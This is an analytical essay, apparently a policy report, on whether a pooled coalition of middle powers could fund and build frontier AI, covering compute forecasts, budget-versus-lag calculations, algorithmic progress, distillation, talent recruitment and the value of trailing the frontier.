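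Money could run short before chips do. The hyperscalers already spend more than their businesses bring in, and the laboratories depend on investors who expect very fast revenue growth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd attributes the recent acceleration in revenue to Anthropic and thinks the company's growth may slow to that of the whole field now that it has caught up with OpenAI. A funding slump would help a pool by slowing the leaders and making chips cheaper, but it would also make finance ministers question putting money into a market that investors were leaving.

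### The Europe 2031 forecast

Europe 2031 forecasts what this slowdown would mean for Europe, a large group of middle powers. It starts from an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the world would have 435 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. It lowers and delays that figure because of the shortage of EUV machines, then divides the total among regions in two ways.

| Region | Share of world AI compute in 2031, default | Share in 2031, high mobilisation |
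|---|---|---|
| United States | just under 70% | about 60% |
| China | 15% | about 13.5% |
| Europe | slightly above 5% | 15% |
| Rest of the world | 11% | slightly less than 11% |

On the default path, companies build most of the European data centres they have announced and policy stays as ambitious as it is now. Europe's share rises from about 5 percent to 8 percent in 2028, then falls back as other regions build faster. On the high-mobilisation path, Europe decides in 2026 to aim for 15 percent, still well below its quarter of world GDP.

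The 15 percent is a target, and the forecast includes no budget for it. Fifteen percent of 370 gigawatts is about 55, compared with 21 on the default path. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the difference would cost about $1.7 trillion, more than three times the largest test budget. Private companies would have to pay for most of it, and Europe 2031 expects many of them to be American companies that Europe has persuaded to build there. The forecast therefore counts chips located in Europe, and a European laboratory might control only a small part of them.

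The default figure relies on a database of planned sites that omits unannounced ones, which partly offsets the listed sites that will fail. Counting in gigawatts overstates China's share of computing capacity because its chips do less work per watt. Its current share is about 11 percent by power but about 5 percent in H100-equivalents. Europe and the United States buy the same chips, so comparing them in gigawatts is sound.

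The United States had roughly 22 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026, if its share of the world's 30 gigawatts was about three quarters. Europe would reach that level in 2031 on the default path, about five years later. On the high-mobilisation path, Europe would have 55 gigawatts that year, a level the United States would reach about four years earlier, in the first half of 2027, if its capacity kept growing 2.2-fold a year. Europe would triple its share of the world's compute but shorten its lag by only about a year.

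### What could speed it up

Chip supply limits how much faster hardware can grow, but researchers can get more out of the same chips. Two datasets from late 2026 suggest that they are doing so at an increasing rate.

OpenAI published the first set in November. During pre-training, a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that loss is the key to understanding progress in AI, and disclosed it for OpenAI's own models even though competitors can use it to see where the company stands.

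The evaluation group METR analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), using the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. METR fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit, whose loss 自由時報 gives as 0.732 in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026).

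A loss that falls seven times as fast does not mean that models improve seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning after pre-training, which the loss does not include. In early December, METR tried to explain why OpenAI's loss record breaks with its earlier trend while two capability indexes do not, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR's tentative answer is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

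Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons. In these data, pre-training barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved a great deal by GPT-6.2.

That pattern suggests the steep line may be a one-time catch-up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated ideas and spare computing power within a few months. This seems at least as likely as a lasting change of pace, so a pool should not extrapolate the slope to 2030. It would still have to match the level OpenAI has already reached.

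### How much of the research AI does

The second set of data concerns Anthropic, which estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude then rated the AI's part in it on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI. "Led" means that the AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work reached at least the level of collaboration between people and AI, but none was fully autonomous.

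Anthropic's own product, Claude, did both the investigating and the grading, so one systematic error could affect the whole result. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access to its data. Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did everything else at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

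METR studied the speed of progress at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October. It examined internal performance data, training compute and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

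The estimate of a doubling is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers move faster, and those developers would include a coalition of middle powers.

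There is also a good argument that Anthropic's speed-up need not lead to another. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a similar acceleration, of about 90 percent, to April 2024, when developers were beginning to train models to reason and AI agents were still of little help in research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist attributes that acceleration almost entirely to OpenAI. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate in this way until late 2025, when it sped up by about the same factor. Each company therefore seems to have doubled its pace once, perhaps when it learned to train reasoning at scale.

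### Why the gap could compound

If AI is doing much of the work, the leaders have an advantage that a pool cannot buy. They use their best models internally before anyone else can, and may never release some. The pool's researchers would have to rely on older public models or whatever access the US government allowed.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how large the advantage may be. Overall progress comes from more training compute and better methods, so if compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to roughly double the pace of progress. Improving methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model where both matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. With experiment compute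 fixed, labour must therefore become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

The same model gives a rough comparison between the leader and a pool. Suppose the leader's internal AI model makes its researchers ten times as productive, while public models make equally good researchers at the pool four times as productive. With equal computing power, the leader's methods would improve √(10 ÷ 4) = 1.6 times as fast as the pool's. If the pool also had only a quarter of the leader's compute for experiments, the factor would be √(2.5 × 4) = 3.2. If it also lost access to American models and had no useful replacement, the factor would be √(10 × 4) = 6.3. The leader would then use its better methods to train a stronger internal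 model, which would increase its labour advantage again. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows why an initial gap might widen even if the pool's budget kept pace.

Cotra observes that a naive extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence within a year, long before a coalition could open its first site. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He divides the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's results persuaded him that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought. They changed his view of the second only slightly, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow the loop later.

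Such a shortage would not help the pool, which already has less compute. Some improvements also help more in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that raises efficiency by 10 percent in a run of 10^20 FLOP but fourfold in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A laboratory that can run only small experiments might reject such a method. Even if it copied the method from a leader, it would gain less than the leader.

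The leaders might slow down deliberately. Pachocki has proposed that laboratories agree on limits for measures such as pre-training loss, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) supports the aim in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warns that a limit on loss would not account for reinforcement learning. A binding limit would help a pool catch up, because its lag would shrink by a month for every month the leaders waited. But the leaders could keep buying chips and collecting ideas while they waited, and they would probably insist that the pool accept the limit too.

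### The test budgets against three frontiers

Combining the pursuit model with the construction schedule gives an estimate of how far behind each budget would leave the coalition. The estimate starts with a leading laboratory that has about 3 million H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2026. Its research compute then grows each year by a factor of 2 if the frontier slows, 3.3 if the frontier holds its current pace, and 5 if it accelerates.

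The pool spends 60 percent of its money on computing, at $50 billion per gigawatt, and uses all of that computing for research. In the fast case, its first chips start running in January 2029 and the last in January 2031. In the typical case, both dates are two years later, so much of the spending falls after the four-year period. If chip performance per dollar rises 49 percent a year, the same money buys 3.3 times as much compute around January 2030, the middle of the fast case, as in January 2027, and 7.3 times as much in the middle of the typical case. These estimates are generous because they apply the improvement to buildings as well as chips.

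The middle budget, for example, pays for 1.2 gigawatts, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents at today's prices and 4.8 million at 2030 prices. At the current pace, the leader will have 4.8 million for research by May 2027. The pool will reach that number in January 2031, 43 months later.

| Budget | Construction | Pool's fleet, H100-equivalents | Lag in compute, slowing frontier (2× a year) | Steady (3.3×) | Accelerating (5×) |
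|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | Fast | 1.2 million | 57 months | 57 months | 57 months |
| $25 billion | Typical | 2.6 million | 73 months | 73 months | 73 months |
| $100 billion | Fast | 4.8 million | 40 months | 43 months | 45 months |
| $100 billion | Typical | 11 million | 50 months | 59 months | 63 months |
| $500 billion | Fast | 24 million | 12 months | 27 months | 33 months |
| $500 billion | Typical | 53 million | 22 months | 43 months | 51 months |

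The smallest budget has the same lag in every column because the leader passed the pool's eventual fleet size during 2026, so the leader's later growth makes no difference. For the other two budgets, a slower frontier shortens the lag because the pool's fleet size is fixed in advance and a slower leader takes longer to reach it. The result was the opposite for a pool with a constant share.

The pool gets within two years of the leader only with the largest budget, and only if the frontier slows. In the fast case, its 24 million H100-equivalents would then be half of the leader's research fleet, enough for a serious competitor. If the leader's fleet grew 3.3 times a year until 2031, it would exceed 350 million, but the supply of chips makes that doubtful. The 27-month lag does not depend on growth lasting until 2031, because at its current pace the leader would pass the pool's eventual 24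 million in the autumn of 2028.

The table leaves out acceleration in research methods. If the doubling that METR found at Anthropic lasts and spreads to other laboratories, a 27-month lag will represent as much progress as four and a half years did before. The table also shows each fleet on the day it is complete, when its position is strongest. A coalition that stopped buying chips then would fall another month behind every month.

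## Whether a pool could get close with less computing power

The lags in the table above are all in computing power. Abecassis and colleagues expect skill to make up much of the difference, as it did for DeepSeek. The record of the best Chinese developers partly supports this. They have stayed four to nine months behind the leaders with perhaps a tenth of the compute. But a pool would probably have less than a tenth, and part of the Chinese developers' success came from training on the outputs of models that the leaders chose to sell.

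### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Researchers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, so a developer needs less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. This is called software or algorithmic progress. If the requirement falls by a factor of three a year, a model as good as Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025, would take 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP three years later. The run would cost $26 million instead of $700 million, and JUPITER could finish it in 23 days.

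Estimates of the actual rate vary widely. One study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, reviewed in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found that the compute needed for pre-training halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year (95 percent interval 1.8 to 6.3). *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a factor of about three from the falling cost of running open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei guessed about four, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

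Most of these figures leave out gains from post-training, where developers have recently made much of their progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes them and guesses a factor of ten a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives higher estimates, of 16 to 60. It tracks the model that needed the least computing power to reach each level that another model had already reached. That is the relevant rate for a follower, but it includes the benefit of copying.

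The data are thin enough to produce absurd estimates of how fast compute efficiency improves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that carelessly comparing individual models could imply a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, in one year. A range of three to ten times a year seems reasonable for a pool's planning.

Software progress lets a follower match the leader's earlier results with less compute, but the leader can use the same discoveries. If both need a third as much compute as before, a tenfold gap is still tenfold. Some discoveries favour the leader because they save more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to one of these, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. An earlier study had put the total gain over a decade at a factor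 of 22,000. In small runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be a factor of only 20, less than hardware improved over the same period. These results extrapolate from experiments far below frontier scale, so the exact factors are doubtful.

Shared progress does shorten the lag in time, because the frontier passed any given level of capability more recently than it passed the corresponding level of compute. With g and r as before and a as the yearly gain from software, the pursuit formula becomes:

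lag in capability, in years = ln(1/r) ÷ [ln(g) + ln(a)]

With a tenth of the leader's compute and g = 5, a follower lags by 10 months if a is 3 and by 7 months if a is 10. These lags are close to what independent tests have found for Chinese models. With a hundredth of the compute, the lag is 14 to 20 months.

The table applies the formula to the three test budgets in the fast construction case, with the leader's compute growing 3.3 times a year.

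| Budget | Lag in compute, January 2031 | Lag in capability, a = 3 | Lag in capability, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | 57 months | 30 months | 20 months |
| $100 billion | 43 months | 23 months | 15 months |
| $500 billion | 27 months | 14 months | 9 months |

The pool would achieve these results only if it learned each of the leader's methods immediately. Learning them six months late would add three to four months to its lag. Software still helps a great deal, and the largest budget might bring a pool about as close to the frontier as Chinese developers are now.

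### What the followers spent

The compute figures below come from Epoch AI, and the scores are from its capability index, which combines many benchmarks. The costs are calculated with the formula used for Grok 4, assuming 40 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Cost of final run | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | $6 million | 139 |
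| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, US | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $46 million | 142 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $700 million | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | $93 million | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot, China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | $6 million | 145 |

Kimi K2 Thinking used about a sixteenth as much compute as GPT-5 and scored five points lower. Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but no plausible error in them would remove the difference.

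The $6 million covers only the final run. At Z.ai, research compute cost about eight times as much as the final runs. That excludes what the leaders spent to discover the methods the follower copied.

Middle-power developers have done less well. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 135, about the same as a Claude model from the previous October. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that Mistral still develops models but has expanded into hosting other developers' models and selling computing capacity. It also reports that Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's money. Leicht counts both Mistral and Canada's Cohere among the firms that never came close to the frontier.

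South Korea is more promising. Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models, according to the Korean science ministry. In 2025 the country had eight notable models, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Brookings calls this striking for a country with so few resources, though the models do not match the best American or Chinese ones. Japan's Noetra, which is backed by 44 companies and organisations, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. It aims to have a general model for text, images and other data around fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around 2030.

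Switzerland's Apertus used about 50% more compute to train than DeepSeek-R1. Its makers wanted an open, transparent model rather than the highest score, so comparing their performance is not quite fair. But Apertus shows that middle powers already have enough compute for a training run like DeepSeek's, though they have lacked a team that can get as much out of that compute.

### How far behind the followers are

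*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes two meanings of a lag in capability. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader was as good as the follower is now. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two differ when either side's progress speeds up or slows down. Nearly all published lags are backward-looking.

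By that measure, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. Government testers have found similar gaps:

- CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April, using a suite of benchmarks.
- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested narrow cybersecurity skills on 70 tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that it found the best open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The gap was longer on extended simulated attacks.
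- The most recent estimate is up to nine months, which Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, links to export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

Other measures show a smaller gap between Chinese and US models. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3 percent by October. These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the scale of the test. On Epoch AI's index, the best model scored 166 in September and the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so a model scoring 3 percent lower would be about four months behind.

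Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, in a ranking by the evaluator Arena. A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which models attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a second test, the models had to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

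The cyber results cover only one field, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score depends on a single benchmark. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, so a foreign customer would have got less from those models than the comparison suggests. Still, a model that leads in web design but fails at hard cyberattacks is behind the frontier in the areas governments care about most.

The lag is probably not shrinking in any lasting way. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* argues that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A leader pulls ahead with an advance, such as reasoning or agents, then others work out what it did and close the gap. This pattern fits the narrowing up to July 2026 and the wider estimate in November.

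A constant lag in months can also mean a growing difference in capability. Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning, so a seven-month lag equaled 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag equals about 8 points.

### Learning from the leaders' models

Followers can catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares how much each approach helps a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute with how much it helps the leaders. It finds that invention gives followers little advantage, since the leaders run more experiments and can pay more for researchers. Copying works, but the leaders copy too, and a follower that learned all of a leader's methods on the day a model was released would still need months to train its own.

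Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, gives followers the clearest advantage. DeepSeek used answers from R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On a test of graduate-level science questions, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 62 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 percent, compared with R1's 71.5 percent. Epoch AI concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capability severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the tests their developers aimed at, and a follower still needs to do its own reinforcement learning.

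On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid using their outputs to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

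The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* observes that Kimi K3's uneven results are consistent with distillation. One possible reason for the unevenness is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so their outputs contain little to learn from in that field. But carrying out a long attack is also harder than building a web page, and a weaker model would fail at it however its developers had trained it.

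If distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of four, the lag formula implies that losing it would add roughly four to six months to the lag. A follower now seven or eight months behind would be about a year behind. That supports the two insiders, since distillation would explain a large part of the followers' position but not most of it.

If the leaders stopped giving outsiders access to their best models, followers would lose a source of training data and the chance to learn from a release that something is possible. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, in seven months. Leicht expects followers to lose both ways of learning once only the US government and a few selected customers can use the best models. Winter-Levy and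 colleagues describe a similar future, in which laboratories block distillation and protect their methods, and the gap between American and Chinese systems grows rapidly.

Distillation would be particularly difficult for a coalition of governments, because they would be openly breaking American companies' terms while asking Washington for chip licences. The coalition could instead train on Chinese open-weight models such as R1, which DeepSeek released without restrictions on use. That would give the pool a good start, but Chinese models themselves trail American ones, and China could stop releasing them.

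### Money and chips without the right team

Meta and xAI had the computing power that a pool would have to buy. At the end of 2025, Meta's laboratory had nearly as much as Anthropic, and by late 2026 xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, had the largest known data centre. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028.

Neither has a leading model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. In November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave the top three places in its ranking to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. SpaceXAI rents much of its capacity to Anthropic, which suggests that the chips are worth more to a competitor than to its own researchers.

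xAI's record is better than this suggests. Within two and a half years of its founding, it released Grok 4, which scored slightly higher than OpenAI's three-month-older o3. A month later GPT-5 scored higher still, with about an eighth of Grok 4's training compute. Money and chips bought xAI a place near the front, but not the efficiency to stay there.

Abecassis and colleagues blame Meta's difficulties partly on a lack of leading researchers. That was a fair explanation in early 2025, but Meta then went on a hiring spree, offering the pay packages that Leicht uses as his benchmark. A year later, Leicht describes its laboratory as troubled by internal conflict. So a pool could raise the money, buy the chips, recruit well-known researchers and still fail because the researchers do not work well together. This would be more likely if twenty-nine governments had a say in the leadership.

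### Whether the researchers would come

The Blueprint's most encouraging number is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues conclude that a partnership might "call home" many of them. For the count, they took the 100 most-cited people who use the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and included anyone who met either condition in October 2025.

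This count is generous. It includes an Indian-born researcher who has spent twenty years in California, although India belongs to neither pool, and professors in Montreal or Zurich who would not need to be recruited back from abroad. Citations also build up over decades and depend on published academic work, while the people who know how to run a frontier training programme now publish little. Leicht's plan needs more than 3,000 people, most of them from the leading laboratories, so 100 would be too few.

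The number does support the more modest claim that many of the best people in the field have no national reason to work for an American company. Some have left American companies for foreign ones, for example moving from OpenAI to Mistral. Whether more would follow depends on pay, computing power and their confidence in the project's leaders.

Former employees of the leading laboratories also bring methods with them. Leicht calls hiring them a somewhat legal form of industrial espionage, and thinks it could close the early gap quickly. He also expects this to stop working as laboratories divide their work into separate compartments and rely more on AI agents, which a pool cannot hire away. If a pool waits until 2029, its recruits may know much less about the whole system.

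### What second place is worth

Abecassis and colleagues maintain that the investment "is not all-or-nothing", because even a partnership that missed the frontier would bring researchers home, collect good data, build infrastructure and help governments use AI. But they add that only frontier-level models would reduce the members' vulnerability. They also argue against deliberately following the frontier, because a follower needs constant subsidy and its slightly worse models slow down the whole economy. The dispute is therefore over whether the value of partial success justifies the price, since a government could get better data centres and research grants without trying to build a frontier model.

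Leicht argues that if the United States restricts access to the best models and those models are decisive, building a follower does not help, because a second-best model would not protect a country and the frontier would be too well hidden to follow. If access stays open, Leicht argues, a country does better to import the models and spend its money on using them well. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that adoption is the contest middle powers can win.

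Both sides assume that being at the frontier matters greatly. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* defends this assumption, arguing that the disadvantage of even a permanent two-month delay could compound as the best models produce gains in research, production and espionage. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) rejects it in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, ridiculing the idea that frontier models are the core of all economic value.

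Some market evidence supports her view. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in July 2026. It also reports that most corporate work does not need the smartest model. But OpenRouter's figures are a poor sample, since most people who use Claude get it elsewhere. Routine office work is also weak evidence about military or scientific uses, where a small advantage may matter more.

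Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that the value of second place depends on the frontier premium and the pace of progress. This is the most useful way to frame the question, but it is discouraging for a follower. A follower has little to offer if the best systems are only slightly better than free ones, and if the gap is wide and growing, following is hardest just when access is most at risk. A home-built follower is most valuable when the gap is between these extremes, and governments cannot know in advance how long that will last. Winter-Levy and colleagues therefore prefer control of a chokepoint in the supply chain, which they think is valuable in almost every future.

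Brookings proposes that the pool give up competing on general-purpose AI and concentrate on critical and industrial uses, such as hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and telecommunications. Buyers there may care more about who controls a system than how well it scores, and may refuse one under Chinese control at any price. Governments could still adapt American or Chinese models where they can do so safely. Under this plan, the pool's models could trail the best ones because their advantage would come from operating data, reliability and legal control.

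The plan would face strong competition from China, which accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings also estimates that it would cost several hundred billion dollars, which is no cheaper than trying for the frontier. But the plan has a better source of money. EU public authorities buy about 2 trillion euros of goods and services a year, and committing a small part of that to the project's products would provide income and data.

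### Partial and delayed access

Leicht's dilemma is convincing at its two extremes, but access can also be late, limited or interrupted.

If foreigners get each American model some months after American users do, a model built at home offers them better capability only if it lags American models by less than that delay. A model with an eight-month lag would give its owners a four-month advantage if the delay were a year, but none if it were two months. A pool that spent $100 billion and lagged by 15 to 23 months would gain nothing in either case. Leicht is therefore right about short delays and, for most budgets, about long ones too.

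Access may also depend on the intended use. If the division between Fable and Mythos hardened, a middle power could buy good office software but no model for its cyber defence or armed forces. A weaker model under its own control would then be valuable, because the alternative would be no model for those uses. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, so a model behind the frontier can help a government test its own networks. That government would still be at a disadvantage against a state with the best models.

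The best argument for a fallback model is that access to a frontier model can be interrupted. During the suspension in June, a government that had moved its tax office or hospitals to Fable would have been glad to have a slightly worse model that nobody could switch off. A fallback also improves a country's position when it negotiates for access. But a country can get both benefits at almost no cost by downloading an open-weight model. A home-built model adds only trust and legal certainty, which matter for defence because Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids most military uses and security services may not trust a Chinese model.

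Leicht concedes most of this. He agrees that followers weaken American leverage and provide secure models for uses that don't need frontier capability, and he would encourage them through ordinary industrial policy. He objects to a consolidated project that costs as much as a serious attempt to reach the frontier but achieves less.

The cost of following the frontier closely depends mainly on how fast frontier costs rise. Z.ai is a good benchmark because its GLM-5.2 was only 4.3 months behind the frontier on the British institute's cyber tasks. If its annual research compute bill of $216 million had to grow 3.5-fold a year, as frontier training costs are doing, it would reach $32 billion in the fourth year. The four-year total would be about $45 billion, excluding staff, which is nearly twice the smallest test budget. If the bill only doubled each year, the total would be about $6.5 billion.
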